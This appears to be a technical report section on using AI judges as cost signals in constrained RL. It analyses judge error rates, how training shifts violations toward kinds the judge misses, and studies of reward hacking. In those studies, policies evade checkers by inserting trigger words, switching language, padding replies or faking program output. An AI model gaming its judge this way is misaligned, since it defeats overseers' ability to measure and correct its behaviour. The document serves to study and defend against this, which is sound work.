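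Labelling mistakes can also greatly distort the miss rate when violations are rare. Suppose 50 of 5,000 replies are true violations, and people mislabel 1% of the compliant replies, about 50, as violations. The judge misses 5 of the real violations and correctly passes 49 of the mislabelled replies. It appears to have missed 54 of 100 violations, or 54%, when its real miss rate is 10%. To prevent this, a second person can recheck every reply labelled as a violation. Rechecking only those where the judge disagreed would make the judge look more accurate than it is, because mistakes that match its verdicts would remain.

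### Do judges miss violations or invent them?

The evidence is mixed on which error is more common. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether models keep following users' instructions, such as writing entirely in capital letters, over a long conversation. To choose a judge, they paired 500 instructions with 500 tasks and had two strong models write one reply that followed each instruction and one that deliberately broke it. Four open models then judged the replies, missing 0.7% to 1.7% of the violations but wrongly rejecting 8.9% to 15.1% of the compliant replies.

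Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that AI judges were much better at recognising valid feedback than invalid feedback. They asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback counts as a violation, they typically missed more than three-quarters of violations and raised false alarms on less than 4% of compliant replies.

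Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these judges still had high accuracy. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be right 90.7% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

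The difference between the two studies probably has several causes. A reply written to break an instruction usually breaks it plainly. The invalid feedback, however, came from models that were meant to give correct feedback, and recognising it meant working out what the student's code did and whether the suggested fix would help. Canaverde and colleagues had also removed any instruction on which three judge models often disagreed, and at least two of those three were among the four models they then tested. Their judges were newer, too.

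Some of the false alarms in *SEQUOR* may not be errors. The labels came from what the writing model was told to do, and people checked only a subset of the replies. A model told to avoid every pronoun in a long answer may well slip, and a judge that notices would be counted as wrong. A model told to break a rule is much less likely to follow it by accident, so this labeling method would produce the same imbalance between the two error rates.

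For the pharmacy, a low miss rate on planted violations therefore shows that the judge can apply the rule. It provides little evidence about whether the judge would catch a recommendation in an otherwise careful explanation. Misses on violations the policy produced itself are better evidence, though there will be fewer of them.

Judges sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. In the feedback study, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or did not match the required format, compared with at most 0.5% in *SEQUOR*. If the training code assigns unreadable verdicts a cost of 0, it misses every violation that received one, so the labelled test should process verdicts with the same code as training.

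### Checking one criterion at a time

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on natural replies and separate criteria, which is closer to how a cost works in constrained training. A small model answered 141 instructions containing 653 requirements, and people marked each requirement as met, partly met or not met. Three people labelled the same tenth of the instructions, and their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

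People marked 555 requirements as met, 65 as not met and 33 as partly met. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, and only three of the 11 set-ups scored higher than the 85.0% from always answering "met".

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much these judges differ. The team also used a score that gives the three labels equal weight. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.64, although its accuracy was only 82.8%. The judges that the team examined label by label were good at recognising met requirements, worse on unmet ones and worst on partly met ones, which they tended to mark as met. A judge could make the same mistake with a reply that hints at a dose and then tells the customer to check with a pharmacist.

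The verdicts were also unstable. When the team ran each judge five times with random sampling, between 3% (Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning) and 35% (Llama 3.2 3B) of requirements received more than one verdict. Turning on reasoning made Haiku more accurate but raised its figure from 3% to 14%. Even without random sampling, reordering or reformatting the judge's prompt changed 3% to 11% of verdicts. The error rates therefore apply only to a particular combination of judge model, prompt and sampling setting, and a developer should measure the exact combination that will run in training.

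### Changes of style, model and topic

In the first section's example, the pharmacy's judge flagged a plain instruction about tablets but passed the same advice told as a story. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real judges have this weakness. The team took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels on at least 99% of them. The team then ran four safety judges on every version.

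| Judge | Missed violations, original | Missed violations, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The story versions raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate by 24 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy fell by only eight points, from 83% to 75%, partly because it also gave fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way. Bulleted lists had very little effect, and news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses but hardly affected the other judges.

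With only 50 harmful replies, one reply changes the miss rate by two percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the original and story versions have the same content, and a jump from 6 misses to 18 is too large to dismiss as noise. The stories weren't written to mislead a judge, and deliberate attacks can cause far more misses. In the same study, one attack made the best of the four judges pass every harmful reply.

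A developer can repeat this test with little effort by rewriting known violations in styles the policy might adopt. A customer service model, for example, could easily drift towards anecdotes or reassuring small talk during training.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the replies. *Coin Flip* selected 2,746 of its labelled replies, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On replies to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B had written them and 58% when a larger Gemma model had. Accuracy varied with the type of attack and the subject of the request too. Moving the cut-off did not help much. For one judge, the chance that a harmful Llama reply scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

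These results exaggerate how bad the judges are in ordinary use. Another safety judge had already flagged every reply in the set, so the set contains few plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and many harmless replies that look harmful. The judges being tested may make the same mistakes as the one that flagged the replies, so whether combining judges helps depends on how much their errors overlap, which a later section covers. Each model's replies were selected in the same way, however, and the comparison between models shows that a judge's accuracy on one model's replies is a poor guide to its accuracy on another's.

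### Telling apart replies to the same prompt

A judge can have low error rates and still give training no signal about which replies to the same prompt break the rule. Suppose the pharmacy model writes four replies to each of 100 prompts. Ninety prompts are about orders and opening hours, and none of the replies to them breaks the rule. The other ten are about doses, and three of the four replies to each break it. A judge that flags every reply to a dose question flags 40 replies, 30 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 97.5%, its missed-violation rate is zero and its false-alarm rate is 10/370, or 2.7%.

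All four replies to each dose question have the same cost, so GRPO has no cost differences to learn from. The judged violation rate stays at 10%, above the 2% limit, and the multiplier keeps rising without affecting what the policy learns.

To detect this, the developer can collect prompts that have both a violating and a compliant reply, and pair the two. The judge gets a pair right if it flags the violation and passes the other reply. If its errors had nothing to do with the prompt, the results would follow from the two error rates:

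- right order: (1 − m)(1 − f)
- wrong order: m · f
- tie: everything else

With m = 20% and f = 2%, the judge should order 78.4% of pairs correctly, reverse 0.4% and tie on 21.2%. For the judge that flags every dose question, the formula predicts 97.3% in the right order, but the judge orders none correctly. A large gap means that the judge's verdicts depend more on the question than on the reply. Planted violations suit this test because each comes with the compliant reply it was made from.

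*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the same problem for general quality. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all replies, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. About three-quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. Choosing the reply it scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

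Ties caused much of the loss. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two replies to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. A yes/no cost has only two values, so ties will be common too, although a tie between two compliant replies does no harm. Asking the judge which of two replies was better nearly eliminated ties and recovered much more of the improvement when there were only two replies to choose from. But a comparison doesn't show whether either reply breaks the rule, so it can't be used to measure the violation rate that is checked against the limit.

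An easy test set can hide the weakness. When Landesberg added replies from a model told to be unhelpful, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the similar replies. In a smaller test, all five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, but the gap varied, and the strongest judge, GPT-5.2, still reached 0.70 within prompts. The study tested how judges choose among finished replies and included no training, so applying its results to a policy update is an inference, though a fairly safe one for GRPO.

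### Why the measurements go out of date

A missed-violation rate is an average over the violations that a particular policy commits, and training changes that mix. Suppose the pharmacy model starts with 50 violations per 1,000 replies. The judge flags all 40 that are plain instructions and passes all 10 that are anecdotes, so its miss rate is 20%. Training then removes 36 of the plain instructions and none of the anecdotes, so the judge misses 10 of the remaining 14 violations, or 71%. The rate rises even though the judge treats each kind of reply as it did before and the model uses anecdotes no more often. If the model learns to use them more often, the rate will rise further.

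The measured false-alarm rate, by contrast, can fall during training. Training suppresses the compliant replies that the judge wrongly flags, so fewer of them appear in new samples.

Jain and colleagues correct the rates a judge measures by assuming that its error rates are stable, which they call "a strong assumption". Their corrected estimates were accurate to within 1.2 percentage points on the six models with expert labels. But none of those models had been trained against the judges, so the result doesn't show that the assumption would hold during training that pushes replies towards whatever the judge passes.

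The developer needs two sets of labelled replies. The first is a fixed set that the judge rescores at intervals, which shows whether the judge has changed, for instance because its provider updated the underlying model. The second is a fresh sample of the current policy's replies, including both those the judge flagged and those it passed. People label these replies to check whether the policy has shifted to ones that the judge scores less accurately.

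## Calculating the true violation rate that a judged limit permits

The pharmacy's 2% limit applies to the share of replies its judge flags. The share that actually breaks the rule may be lower or much higher. If the judge's error rates stay the same while the policy changes, a short formula calculates the true share from the flagged share. But if training shifts the policy's violations towards kinds the judge misses, the true share can be far higher than the formula gives.

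### If the error rates stay fixed

The judge flags a share 1 − m of the violations and a share f of the compliant replies. If v is the true violation rate, then

judged rate = (1 − m)v + f(1 − v) = f + (1 − m − f)v

Training holds the judged rate at or below d, so

v ≤ (d − f) / (1 − m − f)

This step requires 1 − m − f to be positive, so the judge must be more likely to flag a violation than a compliant reply.

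| Missed-violation rate m | False-alarm rate f | Limit d | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 0% | 5% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 6% | 5% | None: even full compliance fails |

The first row uses the error rates from the invented pharmacy batch. Misses let more violations through, while false alarms use up part of the limit. Here, false alarms account for almost two of the five percentage points. Under the pharmacy's actual 2% limit, they would use up the whole limit, so only a policy with no violations would pass. When f is larger than d, even a fully compliant policy exceeds the limit, and λ keeps rising until the policy stops producing some of the compliant replies that the judge wrongly flags.

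Pandit and colleagues tested two cost models on 1,000 labelled replies, and the results show how much f matters. The older model's f was about 91%, and no limit below that is reachable while f stays there. Their new classifier had m = 1.5% and f = 4.7%, so a 5% limit on its flags would permit a true violation rate of only 0.3%. This result is uncertain because the estimate of f is based on only 22 false alarms, and chance variation alone makes anything from about 3% to 7% plausible. If f is 3%, the permitted true rate is about 2%. If f is 7%, the limit is impossible to meet.

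If f drops from 2% to 0% during training, the permitted true rate in the first row rises from 3.8% to 6.3%. A developer who wants a bound that survives this should assume f = 0 and use d/(1 − m). (A later section runs the same formula in the other direction, to estimate v from a measured judged rate.)

### If the judge catches some kinds better than others

Assuming a fixed m is riskier. Suppose there are no false alarms, the limit is 5%, and the judge catches 95% of plain instructions about tablets but only 20% of anecdotes that give the same advice. A policy that breaks the rule only through plain instructions can do so in 5.3% of its replies, while one that breaks it only through anecdotes can do so in 25%.

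If a share vₖ of all replies are violations of kind k, and the judge misses a share mₖ of them and raises no false alarms, the judged violation rate is the sum of (1 − mₖ)vₖ over all kinds. When nine-tenths of a starting model's violations are plain instructions and one-tenth are anecdotes, the judge misses 12.5% of them overall. The fixed-rate formula then gives a maximum true violation rate of 5.7%, but the limit would allow 25% if the mix shifted far enough toward anecdotes. A bound that holds for every mix must use the highest miss rate of any kind. If the judge never catches some kind, there is no bound below 100%.

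Training shifts the mix towards violations that the judge tends to miss. A violation of kind k incurs a penalty of λ when the judge flags it and none otherwise, so its average penalty is λ(1 − mₖ). In the bad-back example from the first section, telling the customer how many tablets to take earned a reward of 3.0, the careful reply earned 1.5, and λ settled at 2. With these catch rates, the plain instruction would score 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1 on average, less than the careful reply. The anecdote would average 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6 if it earned the same reward, so training would favour it over the careful reply.

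Real judges can have gaps of this size. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in the work of AI agents that handled tasks such as refunds. One judge flagged 84% of the "loud" faults, which spoiled the outcome, and 45% of the "silent" ones, which didn't. With a 5% limit and no false alarms, those catch rates would permit true violation rates of 6.0% and 11.1%.

These figures still overstate how well the judge detects violations. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input as for the faultless version. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these cases, depending on the type, because it also flagged faultless replies, including 13 of 17 full-price refunds. A penalty based on such flags discourages refunds but gives the policy no reason to avoid the fault. If the judge flags compliant replies to the same request at a rate fₖ, the expected penalty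 for a violation exceeds that for a compliant reply by λ(1 − mₖ − fₖ).

### How far the mix shifts

The KL penalty limits how far training can change the mix, and the amount follows from the ideal policy given in the first section. For one prompt and a fixed λ, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y)[r(y) − λc(y)] − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

To find the best π, define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp[(r(y) − λc(y))/β] / Z

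where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r − λc = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. If the judge's verdict varies between replies of the same kind, c is the average verdict.

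Suppose the pharmacy's starting model breaks the rule in 10% of its replies to a question about doses. Of all replies, 9% are plain instructions, which the judge always flags, and 1% are anecdotes, which it never flags. The judge also never flags a compliant reply, so m = 10% and f = 0. Customers like direct answers, so both kinds of violation earn 2β more reward than a compliant reply.

The bonus multiplies the weight of every violation by e² ≈ 7.39, and the penalty divides the weight of a plain instruction by exp(λ/β). With λ = 3β, the weights are

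- plain instructions: 0.09 × e⁻¹ = 0.033
- anecdotes: 0.01 × e² = 0.074
- compliant replies: 0.90

They add up to 1.007, and dividing by that total gives a judged rate of 3.3% and a true rate of 10.6%. The last column of the table shows what the fixed-rate formula would give if the developer relied on the original m of 10%.

| λ | Judged rate | True rate | Actual m | True rate according to the formula |
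|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.6% | 45.1% | 10% | 45.1% |
| β | 20.1% | 26.1% | 23% | 22.3% |
| 2β | 8.5% | 15.4% | 45% | 9.4% |
| 3β | 3.3% | 10.6% | 69% | 3.7% |
| 4β | 1.2% | 8.7% | 86% | 1.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 7.6% | 100% | 0% |

At λ = 3β, the true violation rate is slightly higher than the 10% before training and almost three times what the formula gives. The training log would still look good, because the judge flags 3.3% of replies, down from 9% for the starting model.

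The policy gets this result without learning anything new. Every row has 8.2 anecdotes for every 100 compliant replies, because λ penalizes neither. As λ rises, the plain instructions disappear and the remaining replies gain their probability in proportion, so anecdotes grow from 4.5% of replies at λ = 0 to 7.6%. A policy that also learned to write more convincing anecdotes would do worse, as happens in some of the experiments in the next section.

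No multiplier brings the true rate below 7.6%. A developer would get the same figure by letting the unconstrained policy write replies and discarding the ones the judge flags. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points to the equivalent limit in programming. If some wrong programs pass the tests, resampling until a program passes can improve results only up to a point, however much computing is used.

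In practice λ would stop at a finite value. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the ideal policy's average judged cost never rises as λ rises, and that this cost equals the limit at the best λ if that λ is above zero. With a 3.3% limit, λ in the example stops at 3β. The anecdotes make up 7.3% of all replies but add nothing to the judged cost, so they don't push λ higher. The pharmacy's 2% limit would stop λ at about 3.5β, with a true violation rate of 9.4%.

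The floor depends heavily on how much reward a violation earns relative to β. It is 7.6% with a bonus of 2β, but would be 2.9% with a bonus of β and 18% with 3β. Weakening the KL penalty has the same effect as raising the bonus. Halving β without changing the reward would raise the floor from 7.6% to 38%. A strong KL penalty therefore gives some protection against violations the judge misses, provided the starting model rarely commits them, but it also limits improvements in usefulness.

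If the judge caught even one in five anecdotes and the limit stayed at 3.3%, λ would settle at about 3.3β and the true rate would be 6.5% instead of 10.6%. The true rate would also no longer have a floor, although λ would still stop rising once the judged rate reached the limit.

### Forecasting the result before training

A developer can run this calculation on real data. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the closed form to find the multiplier, then trained the policy with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does something similar without training. It samples several replies per prompt from the starting model, then uses binary search to find the λ at which the reweighted judged cost meets the limit.

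With reference labels for the same replies, the developer can also forecast the true violation rate. The developer weights each reply by exp[(r − λc)/β], scales the weights to add up to 1 within each prompt, and averages the weighted share of true violations over the prompts. In the worked example, this forecast would have revealed the problem before training began.

The forecast is rough. A thousand labelled replies would contain only about ten anecdotes, and the result would depend almost entirely on them. The forecast also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, and it does not account for replies that the starting model almost never writes. If the developer trains several policies and keeps the one with the best judged result, this selection adds a further bias called the optimiser's curse, which the section on safety margins covers.

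### A bound that holds for any policy

A proof in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) splits the true breach of a limit into the breach according to the learned score and the score's average error on the trained policy's own replies. For a yes/no cost, this becomes

true rate = judged rate + share of replies that are missed violations − share that are false alarms

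In the worked example, the correction was 1 percentage point for the starting model and 7.3 points for the trained one.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, do not need to measure this correction after training because they use the largest error the score makes on any prompt and reply. Their constraint is a minimum average score for a second group of people, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. They prove that the true breach is at most this largest error plus a term that shrinks as the optimisation continues. This guarantee holds whatever kinds of reply training favours.

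A single blind spot makes the guarantee useless. If the judge always gives one kind of violation a cost of 0 when it should be 1, the largest error is 1, and the upper bound on the true rate is 103.3%. In their main analysis, Latham and Moharrami assume that the true score is a linear function of known features of the reply, so the largest error shrinks with more preference data. They note that if this assumption is false, some error may remain however much data there is. A blind spot can be an error of this kind, for instance if the judge's features don't distinguish an anecdote that gives advice from one that doesn't.

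### Youden's index and the speed of learning

The denominator of the fixed-rate formula, 1 − m − f, is known as Youden's index, J, after a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests. It is the share of violations that the judge flags minus the share of compliant replies that it flags. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that flags violations and compliant replies at the same rate, and negative for one that flags compliant replies at a higher rate.

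The pharmacy judge has J = 0.78. Pandit and colleagues' older cost model has J = 0.09, and their new classifier has J = 0.94. Unlike accuracy, J does not depend directly on how common violations are, so *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses it to summarise how well models detect breaches of 23 rules.

J also determines how much of the true cost reaches the policy. If the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply breaks the rule, the average judged cost is f for a compliant reply and f + J for a violation. GRPO compares each reply with the average for its prompt, so f cancels and only J remains. Gupta and Joshi add that dividing by the spread of the scores introduces a further factor.

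Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of training on this difference. They studied models learning to solve problems from a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. There was no separate cost or limit. The theory groups the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring types, some right and some wrong, and follows the total share of wrong ones, here written v. It is a mean-field theory, meaning that it tracks the average update and ignores the luck of which answers the model happens to sample. The share changes at the rate

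dv/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [v(1 − v)]² · C

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's scores. C is a positive factor that depends on how evenly the model spreads its answers over the types.

Everything on the right-hand side apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero. If J is zero, it shows no systematic change, and if J is negative, it rises until wrong answers dominate. A smaller positive J slows learning, and Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps. They conclude that while J is positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome.

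The experimenters tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted (m) | Correct programs rejected (f) | Problems solved after training |
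|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. At J = −0.1, the checker was only slightly worse than a coin toss, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. The claim about fate, or where training eventually ends up, is much harder to test because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy checkers were still behind the one with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would have ended.

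They also conclude from the two rows with J = 0.3 that accepting wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones. This may not apply to rare violations. Their equation divides by σ, and when 87% of programs are wrong, accepting 70% of those makes σ more than twice as large as rejecting 70% of the correct ones does. That slows learning and fits the result. If only 5% of replies broke a rule, the order would reverse, and the judge with the misses would reduce violations nearly four times as fast. (The paper cites its formulas for the last stage of learning in support of the result, but those formulas favour the other order too.)

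Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, v no longer goes to zero when J is positive. It settles between zero and the starting model's rate, at a point that depends on J, so noise affects the final rate.

### Why "rate, not fate" needs random errors

The theory assumes that every type of wrong answer gets the same average score, which its appendix calls "block symmetry". In the terms used here, every kind of violation has the same miss rate. The experiments satisfied this by design, because the random flips were unrelated to the program's content, so the model could not learn to write wrong programs that were more likely to pass. Under this assumption, wrong answers in the theory spread evenly over their types, but in the pharmacy example they concentrate on the type that the judge misses.

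The result depends heavily on the assumption. For example, two judges might each miss 10% of the starting model's violations and raise no false alarms, so both have J = 0.9. One misses violations at random, and the other always misses anecdotes. The limit is 3.3% for both.

| | Random misses | Anecdotes always missed |
|---|---|---|
| J before training | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Multiplier at the limit | 3.4β | 3β |
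| J after training | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| True violation rate | 3.7% | 10.6% |

With random misses, λ rises a little further to make up for the missed flags, and the fixed-rate formula is exactly right. With the blind spot, J itself falls. For a single prompt, the ideal policy's true violation rate changes with the multiplier as follows:

dv/dλ = −v(1 − v) · J / β

J here is measured on the policy's current replies. It falls from 0.9 to 0.31 at λ = 3β and continues towards zero as λ increases. Each further increase in λ therefore removes fewer violations, and the true violation rate stops falling at 7.6%. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change over time, and their equation then gives the direction of learning at each moment, but it has no term for the decline in J that training itself causes.

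J can be negative for some prompts even when its overall value looks good. Suppose that on questions about kidney disease the judge flags 40% of the careful replies, at random, and never flags an anecdote. If anecdotes are the only violations left on these questions, J is −0.4 for them. Raising λ from zero to 3β would multiply the number of anecdotes per careful reply by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A developer who computes J only over all prompts would miss this, so it is worth calculating J separately for each topic.

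Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their noise differs from the errors of real checkers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* quotes their statement that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases." A second optimistic study has the same restriction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed the test results for all replies to a prompt together. Reversing up to 20% of these groups lowered the average validation score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two. They redrew the random reversals each time a prompt came up, and state that these experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

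The same study shows that J is an incomplete summary even for random errors. Reversing 10% of results gives J = 0.8 whether the reversals affect whole groups or individual replies, but the best score was 0.891 with group reversals and 0.864 with individual ones, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Only two runs used individual reversals, however. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a more serious exception, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when experimenters reversed the rewards for 30% of questions. That gives J = 0.4, which, in theory, should only slow learning.

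*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that when errors depend on the reply, neither the overall error rate nor J reliably indicates how training will go. Gupta and Joshi found no theory of such errors comparable to the one *Rate or Fate?* gives for random errors, and they call this the largest gap in the field. The ideal-policy calculation fills part of this gap by showing where training would end if the policy could only reweight the replies it already writes. It doesn't show how quickly training gets there, or what happens once the policy finds new kinds of reply that the judge passes.

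## Detecting training that exploits missed violations

Whether training finds new kinds of reply that the judge wrongly passes depends more on which errors the judge makes than on how many.

### Errors that training can and cannot exploit

Gupta and Joshi distinguish *random* errors from *systematic* ones, and this distinction explains many of the conflicting results in the 58 studies they surveyed. A random error is equally likely on every violation, so the policy cannot learn to trigger it. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the reply. If the property is in the reply, such as a format or a turn of phrase, the policy can learn to produce it and so exploit the error. If the property is in the prompt, the policy cannot produce it, because customers choose the prompts.

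In the surveyed studies, random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors the policy could exploit stalled it or ruined the model. Errors the policy could not trigger did limited damage. For example, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. These wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps.

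Judge errors that depend on the prompt may do more harm when training limits violations than when it rewards programs for passing tests. A wrong program that passes a leaky test earns no more than a correct one, so training doesn't favour it. But a forbidden reply often earns more reward than a careful one, because customers like direct answers. If the pharmacy's judge never flags advice about vitamins, training will favour the forbidden reply on questions about vitamins. The policy can't steer customers towards asking about vitamins, so the share of those questions limits the damage.

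### A controlled test of exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* is the survey's main source for the distinction. The researchers trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that knew the answers, and added particular errors to the checker. Because they knew the correct answers, they could track the models' true accuracy throughout training. The checker supplied the reward, and there was no separate cost signal. With an accurate checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

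| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
| Accepts any reply containing a certain polite word | Plateau |
| Accepts any reply containing a certain word linked to computer code | Collapse |

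The models learned to avoid the false alarms. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other padded its replies until the language detector misidentified their language. When the checker instead accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left almost no differences between replies for training to use.

Gupta and Joshi report that the model's final accuracy was 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the code word, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. With the polite word, the model put the word at the start and then did the sum as before. With the code word, it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output.

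The team measured this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trait t:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the replies y that contain t

A\* is the number of standard deviations by which a reply's true score exceeds the average for its prompt. When four of eight replies are correct, each correct reply has an advantage A\* of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If the trait appears in four of the eight replies and three of those four are correct, then C = (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If only one of those four is correct, C = −0.5.

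Many further runs used three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when C was positive. Rare phrases with a negative C faded before training could exploit them, but those with a positive C spread along with the correct answers.

In another test, the team made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This checker made strictly fewer errors than the one that accepted near misses on both sides, yet training with it produced a worse model, probably because it rewarded answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

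A plateau could do more harm under a limit than it did here. Suppose the pharmacy's judge passes any reply that contains an anecdote, and anecdotes are common in good replies too. As anecdotes become more frequent, the judged violation rate falls, λ falls with it, and training can optimize the policy for usefulness almost as if there were no limit.

The experimenters also replaced the flawed checker with an accurate one on some steps. When they did this every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required the accurate checker every second step. Even then, the trait usually survived, and the flawed checker went on to accept nearly everything. A developer who mixes human verdicts into training might therefore get a better policy while the judge's figures remain useless for monitoring.

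### Exploitation of ordinary judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI looked for signs that training exploits judges nobody has tampered with. They trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. A weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scored each reply against a rubric written for the question, and that score was the reward. The four runs paired each judge with each subject and kept all other settings the same.

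Three larger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that took no part in training. On the untrained policy's replies, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. In most of its errors, the weak judge marked a criterion as met when the panel had judged it unmet.

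Every 25 steps, the team tested the policy on the same 300 questions and calculated its *exploitation rate*, the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not at the previous test. In this invented example, the panel column shows how many members accept each criterion now.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge before | Judge now | Panel |
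|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the leaflet's maximum dose | 3 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Says when a pharmacist is available | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Lists common side effects | 2 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Explains how to store the tablets | 2 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 7. The whole panel rejects only the side effects criterion, so the exploitation rate is 2/7, or 29%. The pharmacist's hours don't count because the judge's mistake there is not new. If a majority of the panel could reject a criterion, the rate would be 4/7, or 57%, so the published figures are conservative.

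| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The policies trained with the weak judge improved at first. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. When the medical run with the weak judge was repeated on larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points in both.

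The exploitation rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer. If wrong new credits stay at a weight of 100 in every interval while correct ones fall from 156 to 54, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. A developer should therefore track the number of wrong credits too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this number also grew.

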